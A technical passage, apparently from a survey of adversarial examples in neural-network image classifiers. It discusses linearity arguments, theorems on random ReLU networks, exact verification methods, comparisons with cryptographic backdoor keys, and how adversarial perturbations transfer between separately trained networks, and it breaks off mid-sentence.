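The geometric theorems apply to every classifier that makes some mistakes on certain kinds of data. Goodfellow and colleagues instead attributed adversarial examples to the network itself. They argued in 2014 that a network's output is close to a linear function of its input, and that changes too small to notice can greatly change the value of a linear function of thousands of numbers. They based their one-step attack on this argument, and later theorems made the argument precise for networks with random weights.

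### Many small changes that add up

Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the $n$ input coordinates by a weight, adds up the results to get a score $\langle w,x\rangle$, and answers with the sign of the score. An attacker may change every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$. To lower the score as much as possible, she moves each coordinate by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight. The score falls by

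$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^n|w_i|=\varepsilon\|w\|_1 ,$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the $L_1$ norm, the sum of the sizes of the weights. If the average weight has size $m$, the score falls by $\varepsilon mn$. This grows with the number of coordinates, even though no single coordinate changes by more than $\varepsilon$.

Random changes mostly cancel out, so adding $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ to each coordinate at random typically moves the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. If the weights are Gaussian, the attacker's pattern moves it $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$ times as far, which is 22 times for an MNIST digit and 310 times for a 224-by-224 colour image. This is why Goodfellow and colleagues got almost no protection from training on randomly perturbed digits.

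"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested the argument on logistic regression, a purely linear classifier, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% after each pixel was changed by 0.25. The perturbation is made from the signs of the weights, and to a person it doesn't look like it would turn a 3 into a 7.

Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers deliberately keep deep networks nearly linear because this makes them easier to train. The ReLU, for example, is linear on either side of zero. Goodfellow and colleagues don't conclude that deep networks must be fragile. Unlike a linear classifier, a deep network can be constant around each training example and still give different answers to different examples, but ordinary training doesn't require this.

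One can restate the argument in terms of angles. The Euclidean distance from $x$ to the point where a linear score changes sign is $|\langle w,x\rangle|/\|w\|_2$. As a fraction of the input's length, this is

$$\frac{|\langle w,x\rangle|}{\|w\|_2\,\|x\|_2}=|\cos\theta| ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the weights and the input. In $d$ dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given input, and $|\cos\theta|$ is about $1/\sqrt d$. A linear classifier with random weights is therefore very fragile when $d$ is large.

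### One gradient step on a random network

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that much the same is true of a network with a hidden layer. Their network has $k$ hidden units and computes

$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt k}\sum_{\ell=1}^k a_\ell\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle w_\ell,x\rangle).$$

The entries of each $w_\ell$ are Gaussian with variance $1/d$, each $a_\ell$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and the network classifies $x$ by the sign of $f(x)$. The input has Euclidean norm $\sqrt d$, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size.

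Each $\langle w_\ell,x\rangle$ is then a standard Gaussian. The ReLU replaces the negative half of these numbers with zero, so the average square of a hidden unit's value is $\tfrac12$. Since the signs $a_\ell$ are random, the sum behaves like a random walk, and $f(x)$ is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation $\sqrt{1/2}\approx0.71$.

The gradient is the sum of $a_\ell w_\ell/\sqrt k$ over the units that are on. Each $w_\ell$ has length close to 1 and about half of the units are on, so the gradient's length is also about 0.71. Neither number depends on $d$.

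If the gradient stayed constant, the network's answer would flip after a distance of $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|$. This ratio behaves like the absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable, so it is below 1 for 68% of random networks and below 2 for 95%. A step of length 1 is 3.6% of the input's length at $d=784$ and 0.26% at $d=150{,}528$.

The gradient stays nearly the same because few units switch on or off. A step of length 1 changes $\langle w_\ell,x\rangle$ by about $1/\sqrt d$, so a step in a random direction switches about 1.1% of the units at $d=784$ and under 0.1% at $d=150{,}528$. (These percentages are not from the paper.) Bubeck and colleagues prove that the gradient changes by a vanishing fraction of its length over any distance much smaller than $\sqrt d$. For the ReLU, their proof requires somewhat more hidden units than input coordinates, but not exponentially many. In their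 experiments with one hidden layer, a single gradient step flipped the answer on all 10,000 samples once $d$ and $k$ were above about 50.

They also note that the attacker can use the same direction for different inputs. In a ReLU network, she can step along $\sum_\ell a_\ell w_\ell$, which doesn't depend on $x$. By the same kind of calculation as above, she has to go about 1.4 times as far as she would along the gradient. So anyone who can read the weights of an honest random network can compute one direction that flips the network's answer on most inputs, although the current answer determines whether to step forwards or backwards. The key in the cosine backdoor can be reused across inputs in much the same way.

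### Deeper and convolutional networks

Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first theorem of this kind in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*. The theorem covers networks of any fixed depth in which every layer is much narrower than the one before. In these networks, following the gradient for a distance of about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors, flips the answer on most inputs.

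They stress that the geometric theorems rely on how the inputs are distributed, while their own result holds for any distribution, including those for which a robust classifier exists. They consider those cases the interesting ones, because people can do the task without being fooled.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, removed the requirement that the layers shrink. Their proof depends on an inequality that holds for any function with a gradient. For a step $u$,

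$$\big|f(x+u)-f(x)-\langle u,\nabla f(x)\rangle\big|\leq\|u\|\,\sup_{\|v\|\leq\|u\|}\|\nabla f(x+v)-\nabla f(x)\| .$$

The left side is the error from treating $f$ as linear. If the gradient changes little within the length of the step, the error is small and the step works. Bartlett and colleagues prove this for random networks of fixed depth, with a step of at most a constant times $\|x\|/\sqrt d$.

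The constant grows exponentially with depth, and the theorem requires enormous layers. Ignoring a constant, the proof as written assumes that the narrowest layer has at least $(\log d_{\max})^{240\ell}$ units, where $\ell$ is the number of hidden layers and $d_{\max}$ is the largest width. Even with one hidden layer, the smallest width that satisfies this, apart from trivially small ones, has over 700 digits. The experiments by Bubeck and colleagues are better evidence for networks of ordinary size. They tried up to six hidden layers and could still flip every sample, though deeper networks had to be wider. Bartlett and colleagues also show that adversarial examples disappear at extreme depth, because a random network whose depth is a large enough power of $d$ computes a nearly constant function.

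Most image classifiers are convolutional: they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that random networks of this type have adversarial examples too, whatever their width, but doesn't show how to find them. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that a single gradient step of constant length finds an adversarial example with probability at least 95%. When most coordinates of the input are not close to zero, the step's length is again about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$. Their proof covers smooth versions of the ReLU but not the ReLU itself, and it requires that the layers not widen much from one to the next.

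These theorems explain the first three of the five facts for random networks: nearly every input has an adversarial example, it is close by, and one gradient step reaches it. The theorems involve no secret and no assumption about computational hardness. But a network with random weights is useless as a classifier, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks stay nearly linear after training.

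### What training does

In a small test, Daniely and Schacham trained networks with 2 to 8 layers to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, with each image scaled to length 28, which is $\sqrt{784}$. For most of the 1,000 digits they tried, gradient descent found an adversarial example at a distance of a few units, whereas the distance for a random network would be about 1. Training therefore seems to have made the networks somewhat more robust than random ones, but they were still fragile.

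Many sets of weights can fit the same training data, and gradient descent tends to settle on particular kinds even when nothing in the training objective favors them. Researchers call this tendency its *implicit bias* and have mostly studied it to explain why networks do well on new data. Vardi and colleagues (2022), and Frei and colleagues in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023), showed that it can also lead to fragile networks.

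*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes both results and proves a more concrete one for a similar task. The data form $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions. The cluster centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are orthogonal and have length $\sqrt d$, and each input is a centre plus standard Gaussian noise. Each cluster belongs to one of two classes, which have similar numbers of clusters. A two-layer ReLU network has to learn to predict an input's class.

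This task has a robust solution, in which each hidden unit responds to one cluster and stays off for the others. Such a network classifies nearly every input correctly even after a perturbation whose length is of order $\sqrt d$. The earlier papers proved that gradient descent converges in the long run to solutions that are accurate but much less robust. Li and colleagues follow the training itself and show that each hidden unit's weights approach an average of the cluster centres in one class.

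The network then behaves roughly like a linear classifier with the weights

$$v=\sum_{j\in J_+}\mu_j-\sum_{j\in J_-}\mu_j ,$$

where $J_+$ and $J_-$ are the clusters of the two classes. An input from cluster 1 in the positive class gets a score of about $\langle v,\mu_1\rangle=d$, and $v$ has length $\sqrt{kd}$. The attacker can therefore erase the score by moving a distance of

$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{kd}}=\sqrt{d/k}$$

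against $v$. She moves the input slightly towards all the centres of the other class and slightly away from all those of its own, and the small effects add up just as in the linear argument. In the robust network, each unit has a threshold, so it ignores small movements. (This calculation simplifies the proof, but gives the same distance as the theorem.)

Robustness falls by a factor of $\sqrt k$, which doesn't grow with the dimension. A typical input in this task has length $\sqrt{2d}$, so the attacker needs a change of $1/\sqrt{2k}$ times that length. With 10 clusters this is 22%, which is not a small change. To match the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 6%, the task would need about 130 clusters. Feature averaging could therefore explain fragility on real images only if a network averages over many features.

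Li and colleagues also prove that more detailed labels solve the problem. If the trainer labels each input with its cluster and not just its class, gradient descent learns the clusters separately, and merging the clusters into two classes gives a classifier that is as robust as possible. They report that more detailed labels also improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

This account of features differs from that of Ilyas and colleagues. In the cluster task, each centre is a robust feature, and the network is fragile because of how it combines them. The task also differs from those that Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn built, because an efficient algorithm can learn the robust classifier. But the theorem covers only a two-layer network with a fixed output layer and very small initial weights, trained on data whose cluster centres are exactly orthogonal.

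### Linear classifiers that resist attack

The original argument is incomplete because the score itself may grow with $n$, along with the amount by which the attacker can move it. For example, replacing each pixel of an image with four copies, and keeping the same weight on each copy, makes both $\langle w,x\rangle$ and $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ four times as large, so the attacker gains no advantage.

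*Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati, 2021) describes an objection that Tanay and Griffin made to this view in 2016. They argued that if linearity caused adversarial examples, all linear classifiers should be vulnerable, and the problem should get worse in higher dimensions. They constructed a linear classifier without adversarial examples and showed that the effect need not grow with the dimension.

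By the angle formula, a linear classifier is fragile if its weights are nearly at right angles to the inputs, and robust if they point the same way. Random weights are nearly at right angles to almost any input, so the objection does not affect the theorems about random networks. The linear classifier for Nakkiran's all-black and all-white images, by contrast, has weights aligned with the images, so it withstands large changes to every pixel. Tanay and Griffin's own explanation also concerns angles, since they hold that adversarial examples arise when the decision boundary lies close to the sheet that contains the data but is tilted relative to it.

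In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li and colleagues tried to test linearity directly. They trained MNIST networks with different amounts of weight decay, which penalises large weights, and attacked them with the one-step method. Stronger decay changed how confident the networks were in their wrong answers, but had no consistent effect on how often they were wrong. This was not a strong test of the argument, because halving all the weights of a linear classifier halves both its score and the attacker's effect on that score, so the distance to the boundary stays the same.

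### Networks that bend on the way to the adversarial example

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and it passes between pieces when a unit switches on or off. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed an algorithm that finds every such switch along a straight line between two inputs. They applied it to the line from an image to the adversarial example that the one-step attack produces.

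Goodfellow and colleagues' view, read most strictly, implies that an input and its adversarial example lie on the same linear piece of the network. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the line between them crosses many pieces, and more than a line of the same length in a random direction does. The median ratio was 1.36 in one set of measurements on ordinarily trained networks. Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer pieces along such lines. If excessive linearity caused the fragility, we would expect these robust networks to be less linear, but they were more linear.

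A step can cross many linear pieces even where the network is nearly linear. In a random two-layer network with 10,000 hidden units and $d=784$, a random step of length 1 switches about 114 units and so crosses more than a hundred pieces, but the gradient hardly changes because the other units don't switch. The theorems need only approximate linearity at the scale of the step, so Bartlett and colleagues allow jumps in the gradient, as long as they are small compared with the gradient's length.

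Sotoudeh and Thakur anticipated this reply and tested it. They compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line to the adversarial example, and found an average error of over 250%. This is strong evidence that the trained networks don't meet the condition in the theorems, so the proofs don't directly apply to them.

Sotoudeh and Thakur's figure is weaker evidence against the linear explanation itself, because a nearly constant gradient is sufficient for the score to change almost linearly, but not necessary. The change in the score depends only on the part of the gradient that points along the step. If the gradient keeps this part but gains a new part at right angles to the step, two and a half times as long, the error is 250%, but the score still changes exactly as a linear function would. The figure doesn't separate the two parts. A single step often succeeds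 on ordinary networks, which suggests that the part along the step keeps roughly its direction.

The greater linearity of robust networks is also consistent with the theorems. On this account, a network is fragile when its gradient is large compared with its score, and adversarial training can shrink the gradient while making the network more linear. But "too linear" is a poor description of what the theorems prove, because linearity alone doesn't make a network fragile. Near-linearity makes a network that is already fragile easy to attack with one step.

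### Is a backdoor key smaller than a natural perturbation?

The results on random networks let us test the fourth difference that Goldwasser and colleagues claim, that a backdoor needs a much smaller perturbation than a natural adversarial example. Their figure of $\sqrt d$ for natural examples is only the geometric upper limit, and a gradient step may be much shorter.

For the comparison to be fair, the step and the key should apply to the same kind of network. The cosine network is much steeper than the ReLU network, since each cosine goes through a whole turn when $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ changes by 1. If its last-layer weights are random and their squares add up to 1, its output is about 0.7 in size and its gradient has length about $2\pi\sqrt{d/2}$. A gradient step of about

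$$\frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt d}$$

then flips the answer. (This estimate is not from any of the papers.) Over such a short step each cosine turns by only about $1/\sqrt d$ radians, so the network is very nearly linear.

The table compares the sizes. The rows on concentration show how large a change is enough to turn half of all inputs into errors if the classifier gets 1% of inputs wrong. The constant $c$ determines how many coordinates the key occupies.

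| Perturbation | Measure | $d=784$ | $d=150{,}528$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration, random bits | Coordinates changed | 33 | 451 |
| Concentration, Gaussian inputs | $L_2$ | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Gradient step, random ReLU network | $L_2$ | about 1 | about 1 |
| Gradient step, random cosine network | $L_2$ | 0.006 | 0.0004 |
| Cosine key, $c=2$ | Coordinates changed | 28 | 388 |
| Cosine key, $c=2$ | $L_2$ | 10.6 | 39 |
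| Cosine key, $c=5$ | Coordinates changed | 4 | 11 |
| Cosine key, $c=5$ | $L_2$ | 3.9 | 6.6 |

The key changes fewer coordinates than the geometric bound. The difference is slight for $c=2$ and large only for $c=5$, where the security proof gives no useful guarantee at these sizes.

The claim fails in $L_2$ norm. With $c=2$ and $d=784$, the key is nearly 2,000 times as long as the gradient step on the same kind of network, and the ratio is even larger for the bigger image. Training the last layer can increase the output and the length of the step needed, but a random push of length about 1 still works, which is shorter than any key in the table.

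The number of coordinates doesn't support the claim either, because the bound in the first row is far from what an attacker needs on a cosine network. If the last-layer weights are random, the random push works on that network even when the attacker changes only one coordinate, by about 1.

The signature backdoor needs a much smaller change. On a CIFAR-10 image, its key holder moves the input by at most 0.18, or 0.65% of the length of a mid-grey image. But Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi found that, on generated images of that size, a change of about 0.02% was enough to fool ordinary networks on a quarter of the images. The key holder needs a clearly smaller change than an attacker without the key only when the honest network is robust, as the majority vote on bit strings is. Such a network has no natural adversarial examples at that distance to compare with.

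## Do ordinary networks have adversarial examples that attacks miss?

Gradient attacks find an adversarial example near practically every image an ordinary network classifies, but they may miss others. A *hidden adversarial example* is one that no efficient keyless attack can find, like the trigger of a signature backdoor. If cryptographic hardness plays a part in trained networks, they should contain hidden examples, as frozen Gaussian layers contain hidden pairs. The other explanations don't require hidden examples. Fragile features and near-linearity explain the examples that gradient attacks find, and if adversarial examples exist because robust classifiers are too hard to learn, the difficulty lies in training the network rather than in attacking it.

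An ordinary network may have adversarial examples that are closer to the original image than the ones attacks find. When a network has been robustly trained, attacks also fail on some images, and those images may still have adversarial examples that the attacks missed.

### A search that cannot miss

Researchers need a method that finds an adversarial example whenever one exists. Such a method exists for small ReLU networks. Once we fix which hidden units are on, the network's output is a linear function of its input. Checking for an adversarial example within an $L_\infty$ distance is then a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. But if $k$ units could be either on or off, there may be $2^k$ patterns to check.

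Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, put all the patterns into one problem, in which some variables may take only whole values. Suppose the input $z$ of a unit can range from $l<0$ to $u>0$ under the allowed perturbations. The unit's output $y$ then equals $\max(z,0)$ exactly when

$$y\geq z,\quad y\geq0,\quad y\leq ua,\quad y\leq z-l(1-a),\quad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

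With $a=0$, the second and third constraints force $y$ to be 0. With $a=1$, the first and fourth force $y=z$.

The solver uses *branch and bound*. It first allows each $a$ to be any number between 0 and 1, which only adds possibilities. If this easier problem has no solution, no adversarial example exists. Otherwise, the solver picks a unit, tries $a=0$ and $a=1$ separately, and repeats. In one of the paper's digit classifiers, $a$ could be either 0 or 1 for an average of 121 of the 4,804 hidden units, but the solver examined only about two cases per image to determine whether each test image had an adversarial example.

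### How often the attack fails

Tjeng and colleagues compared this method with projected gradient descent (PGD) on networks trained for robustness. Some of the networks used adversarial training, and the rest used certified training, which minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. They gave the solver up to 20 minutes per image.

The table's third and fourth columns include images that the network gets wrong without any attack. The last column, calculated from the published figures, leaves those out. It shows how often PGD failed to find an adversarial example for images proven to have one.

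| Network and training | Limit | PGD succeeds | Example proven to exist | Undecided | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional, adversarial | 0.1 | 4.10% | 4.21% | 3.00% | 3% |
| MNIST, two hidden layers, adversarial | 0.1 | 9.03% | 9.74% | 0 | 12% |
| MNIST, one hidden layer, certified | 0.1 | 11.51% | 14.36% | 16.45% | 28% |
| MNIST, convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 0 | 11% |
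| MNIST, convolutional, certified | 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 0 | 18% |
| MNIST, convolutional, certified | 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 0 | 21% |
| MNIST, convolutional, certified | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 0 | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, certified | 2/255 | 48.23% | 49.84% | 0.36% | 15% |
| CIFAR-10, residual, certified | 8/255 | 76.52% | 77.29% | 0.31% | 18% |

Attacks do miss adversarial examples, sometimes many. But most misses probably happen when the closest adversarial example is only just inside the perturbation limit. In a separate test with one random starting point per image, Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD nearly always succeeded when the closest adversarial example was well inside the limit, and failed much more often when it was close to the limit. Distance isn't the whole explanation, because PGD also did worse on networks trained against larger perturbations when the closest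 example was equally far away.

None of the networks in the table were trained in the ordinary way. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) tested one that was in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*. It was a digit classifier with three layers of 24 hidden units and an accuracy of 97%. They took 10 images of digits and tried to make the network misclassify each one as each of the nine other digits. For each of these 90 tasks, they started from an adversarial example found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, an iterative method that minimises the size of the perturbation. They then used an exact verifier to search for adversarial examples closer to the original image, until it proved that none was closer by more than 0.001.

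The verifier finished 38 of the 90 tasks under the $L_\infty$ norm. In those 38, the attack's adversarial examples were on average 0.042 away from the original inputs, while the closest possible ones were on average 0.038 away. The verifier shortened the distance by about 12% on average. Across all the tests, it shortened the distance by 30% or 40% in many individual cases.

Marro and Lombardi (2023) made a larger comparison in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*. They trained 18 small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a third of them in the ordinary way, and attacked each on more than 2,200 images. For every image, they kept the closest adversarial example found by a pool of seven attacks, then ran the solver by Tjeng and colleagues to find the true shortest distance to one. The attacks' distances were on average 4.1% too long for MNIST and 2.2% too long for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10,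 the difference was less than one brightness step for 98% of images. The averages exclude the 12% of MNIST images and 16% of CIFAR-10 images on which the solver didn't finish.

A cryptographic trigger would produce a much larger gap than any measured on small networks. With a signature backdoor, every CIFAR-10 image could have an adversarial example within one brightness step per colour value, even where attacks find none within eight.

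### The 2026 verification competition

Verifiers have improved a great deal since 2017. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for thirteen tools on 3,373 main-track problems, which include image classifiers, aircraft collision avoidance and power grids. The winner, α,β-CROWN, found counterexamples for 1,182 problems and proved that 1,982 others had none. It gave no correct answer for the remaining 6% or so.

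One entrant, SuperSimple, looks for counterexamples only with PGD and found 1,007, which is 175 fewer than the 1,182. That difference doesn't measure how many adversarial examples a good attack would miss in trained networks, because SuperSimple has results for fewer benchmarks than the winner and some of the problems are artificial. Fifty of the problems, for example, are solvable logic puzzles encoded as networks. Networks can also be trained to have counterexamples that attacks miss, and *SoundnessBench* (2024) planted 206 of these in 26 networks.

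A benchmark of small vision transformers comes closer to the right test because it excludes every image on which PGD, with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, found an adversarial example within 1/255. Any counterexample that a verifier finds on the remaining images is therefore one that a strong attack missed. The competition's overall totals don't separate these counterexamples from the others.

Ladner and colleagues report that, before the competition, the designer of another benchmark ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers with certified training, using 10,000 images for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier timed out on 5% of the 60,000 tasks, leaving those cases undecided. The highest timeout rate was 14%, for a wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255. This network classified 85.4% of clean images correctly, and the verifier certified 60.3%. For more than half of the images in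 that 25.1-point gap, the verifier did not determine whether an adversarial example exists.

### Hidden examples and weak attacks

An attack can also fail because the gradient it follows is useless. If we multiply all of an ordinary network's class scores by 100, their order doesn't change, so the network gives the same answers and has the same adversarial examples. But the usual loss converts scores into probabilities using exponentials. If the correct class was ahead by 10, it is now ahead by 1,000, and the next class gets a probability of about $e^{-1000}$. A computer rounds this to zero, so the gradient of the loss becomes exactly zero and PGD has no direction to follow. An attacker who uses the raw scores instead can find adversarial examples as easily as before.

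Many proposed defences seemed strong only because of *obscured gradients* of this general kind. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke seven defences from papers just accepted at a leading machine-learning conference by getting around their obscured gradients. Marro and Lombardi list other defences that better attacks broke, including defensive distillation, ensembles of weak defences and several methods for detecting adversarial inputs. Before those attacks appeared, someone could have mistaken the remaining adversarial examples for hidden ones. The failure of every known attack is therefore weak evidence that no efficient attack exists.

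Marro and Lombardi suggest a different reason why defences keep failing. An attacker has to find one perturbation that works, but a defender has to find weights for which no perturbation works. Assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, they prove that the defender's problem is harder in the worst case, even for a single input. However, the proof uses networks built to encode logical formulas, so it doesn't show that either problem is hard for networks trained on images.

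Exact verification doesn't follow gradients, so it can distinguish real robustness from obscured gradients. Carlini and colleagues used it to test adversarial training on their small digit network. In the 35 tasks that the verifier finished for the network both with and without adversarial training, the average distance to the closest adversarial example more than quadrupled, from 0.039 to 0.165. The gain in robustness was therefore real, at least for this network and these digits.

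They also looked at why the Carlini–Wagner attack sometimes missed the closest example. It had converged on a worse one nearby, and random restarts didn't help much. But when they moved the image a small step towards the closest example, gradient descent reached it. A signature trigger is different, because a signature with even one wrong bit is normally invalid. A small step towards a signed image therefore doesn't change the network's output and gives the attacker no new information.

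### What exact verification can't settle

The networks with known exact distances may be too small for cryptographic hardness to appear. SHA-256, a hash function that many signature schemes use, takes over 100,000 logic gates, so the digit network that Carlini and colleagues tested, with 72 hidden units, is too small to contain a practical signature check. Cryptographic hardness proofs also guarantee nothing at such small sizes. Larger networks could have adversarial examples that attacks miss even if the small ones have none.

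Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a given distance is *NP-complete*. An efficient method that worked for every such classifier would therefore also solve many other problems that computer scientists believe to be infeasible. If that belief is correct, some networks must have adversarial examples that are hard to find. But the theorem is about the hardest cases, while cryptography needs problems that are hard for nearly every random key. The theorem also doesn't establish whether ordinarily trained networks are among the hard cases.

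The test also cannot find examples that are hidden from every practical search, because a verifier that finds an adversarial example in 20 minutes is itself a practical attack that needs no key. Examples hidden that well would be among the undecided cases. On a network with signature triggers within the perturbation limit, a verifier could neither find a trigger nor prove that there was none, so it would run out of time.

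But a simpler explanation for timeouts is that many hidden units could be either on or off, which makes timeouts common whatever the network has learned. To make the network with 16.45% of images undecided easier to analyse, Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the weights in its first layer and the smallest 25% in its second to zero, and rescaled the rest. The error rate on clean images barely changed, from 4.18% to 4.22%, but the undecided share fell to 3.2%. The share of images with a proven adversarial example rose by less than one percentage point, while the share proven to have none rose by more than twelve. Although these results come from an altered network, they suggest that most of the undecided images had no adversarial example.

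Measuring the distance to the closest adversarial example also can't reveal a hidden one that lies further away. An ordinary network could have a signature trigger near every image, and the comparisons would not show it, because the closest adversarial example would still be one that gradients can find. Only a proof that no adversarial example exists within a certain distance rules out hidden ones in that range. Researchers have such proofs for many images, but mostly on networks trained for robustness.

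To support the cryptographic view, someone would have to train a series of ordinary networks of increasing size and show that they have adversarial examples much closer to the original inputs than any attack can find. The computation needed to find those examples would have to grow much faster than the networks, and the gap would have to remain when new attacks are tried. A proof like the one for frozen random layers, showing that finding these examples would solve a hard lattice problem, would be even better evidence because it would also cover future attacks.

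If the gap stayed at a few per cent as exact methods were extended to larger networks, that would be evidence against the view that cryptographic hardness hides adversarial examples in trained networks. Bubeck and colleagues' view that robust classifiers are too hard to learn would be unaffected, because it doesn't require adversarial examples to be hard to find.

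## Do adversarial perturbations come from the data or from the random weights?

The accounts also disagree about the adversarial examples that attacks do find. Two networks trained separately for the same task start from different random weights but learn from similar data. If a perturbation made for one network also fools the other, it can't depend only on the first network's random weights.

### What each account predicts

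| Account | What determines the perturbation | Does it fool a separately trained network? |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor key | A secret, or one corrupted random draw | No more often than random noise of the same size |
| Near-linearity with random weights | The random weights | Hardly ever |
| Near-linearity after training | Weights that training has fitted to the data | Yes, if both networks end up with similar weights |
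| Fragile features | Patterns in the data | Yes, if both networks learn the same patterns |

The second row comes from a short calculation that is not in any of the papers. Take two random ReLU networks of the kind Bubeck and colleagues studied, with independent weights and 784 input coordinates. A step of length 1 along the first network's gradient usually flips that network's answer. Because the two networks' gradients are nearly at right angles, the same step typically changes the second network's output by only 1/28 of that output's usual size, so the second network's answer flips about 1% of the time.

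The first row mentions noise because the key in the cosine backdoor has a large norm. Adding the key to the input of a cosine network with a different random first layer would change the answer about half the time, but so would adding any random vector of the same norm. Transfer is therefore informative only if the perturbation changes the answer more often than random noise of the same norm does.

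The cosine key works on every network with the same random first layer, even if the later layers were trained on different data. A perturbation based on fragile features should instead work on networks with different random weights, as long as they learned from similar data.

The table leaves out the geometric and hardness accounts, which say less about whether an attack on one trained network will fool another.

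### Transfer on handwritten digits

Szegedy and colleagues tested transfer between two MNIST networks, one with two hidden layers of 100 units and the other with two of 200. The larger network misclassified 6.6% of the adversarial examples made for the smaller one, and the smaller network misclassified 20.3% of those made for the larger one. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors in either network, although it was larger than the adversarial perturbations, which averaged about 0.06. The perturbations therefore caused far more errors than noise, but most of them didn't transfer.

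The rates are low partly because the attack looked for the smallest perturbation that fooled the first network, so its examples lie only just across that network's decision boundary. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured how much larger a perturbation must be to fool a second network too. For one pair of ordinarily trained digit networks, the first network's boundary was an average of 1.64 from the input in the adversarial direction, and the two boundaries were an average of 0.32 apart. A perturbation about a fifth larger will therefore often fool both networks. The boundaries were also close together in random directions and toward digits from other classes, so the networks had learned similar boundaries overall.

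They also counted how many different directions transfer. If the loss is nearly linear, an attacker who may go $t$ times as far as the gradient direction requires has about $t^2$ mutually perpendicular directions to choose from. Each direction needs a cosine of at least $1/t$ with the gradient, and the squares of these cosines add up to at most 1.

Tramèr and colleagues tested two fully connected digit classifiers with perturbations of length up to 5. They found an average of 44 such directions per image on the first network, and 25 of these also fooled the second. Random combinations of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. When they tested two convolutional networks, the attack found 15 directions on the first, and only about 2 of these also fooled the second.

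A length of 5 is large for a digit, about 0.18 per pixel, but noise can't explain the result. In the experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, or a length of about 8.4, caused errors on at most 5% of images in the two networks with hidden layers.

### Transfer between modern architectures

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested whether adversarial perturbations transfer between networks on ImageNet photographs. They attacked four small networks, allowing changes of up to 16/255, and tested the altered images on eight larger networks. For ordinarily trained networks, the larger ones averaged 32.9% accuracy on these images, compared with 78.3% on clean images.

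Individual results vary widely around the average. The table shows the accuracy of three of the larger networks on images made to fool each of the smaller ones. DenseNet, EfficientNet and MobileNet are families of convolutional networks. ViT is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Network attacked | DenseNet201 | EfficientNet-B7 | ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
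| None (clean images) | 74.8% | 76.2% | 83.8% |
| DenseNet121 | 8.5% | 26.0% | 53.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 15.1% | 14.4% | 43.9% |
| MobileNetV2 | 27.0% | 37.7% | 60.4% |
| ViT-Tiny | 34.3% | 41.8% | 33.9% |

Each of the three networks was most vulnerable to images made for its smaller relative. This suggests that the data alone don't determine the perturbation, because the architecture also influences which patterns a network learns from them. But even between MobileNetV2 and ViT-Base, the pair with the least transfer, accuracy fell by 23 percentage points.

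Perturbations made for adversarially trained networks transferred even better, reducing the accuracy of ordinary networks to 26.6% and that of other adversarially trained networks to 13.2%. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes networks rely on features that other networks also use, such as an animal's head and legs. This fits the feature account, but the adversarially trained networks had trained against changes of only 2/255, an eighth of what the attack allowed.

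All these networks were trained on ImageNet, so they could have learned the same quirks of those particular images. Szegedy and colleagues had already tested this possibility on MNIST by splitting the training set into two halves of 30,000 digits. They report that a relatively large fraction of the adversarial examples made for a network trained on one half also fooled networks trained on the other.

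### Why trained networks share perturbations

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that their linear account explains transfer. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) illustrates the idea with two logistic regressions, each trained on a different subset of MNIST 3s and 7s. They learn similar weights, so their adversarial examples are similar. Near-linearity explains why a small step is enough to fool each classifier, but the classifiers share the direction of that step because they learned it from similar data.

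An attacker can even compute such a direction without any network. Tramèr and colleagues took the difference between the average inputs of two classes and moved inputs along it. If the average 3 is $\mu_3$ and the average 7 is $\mu_7$, the perturbation for a 3 is

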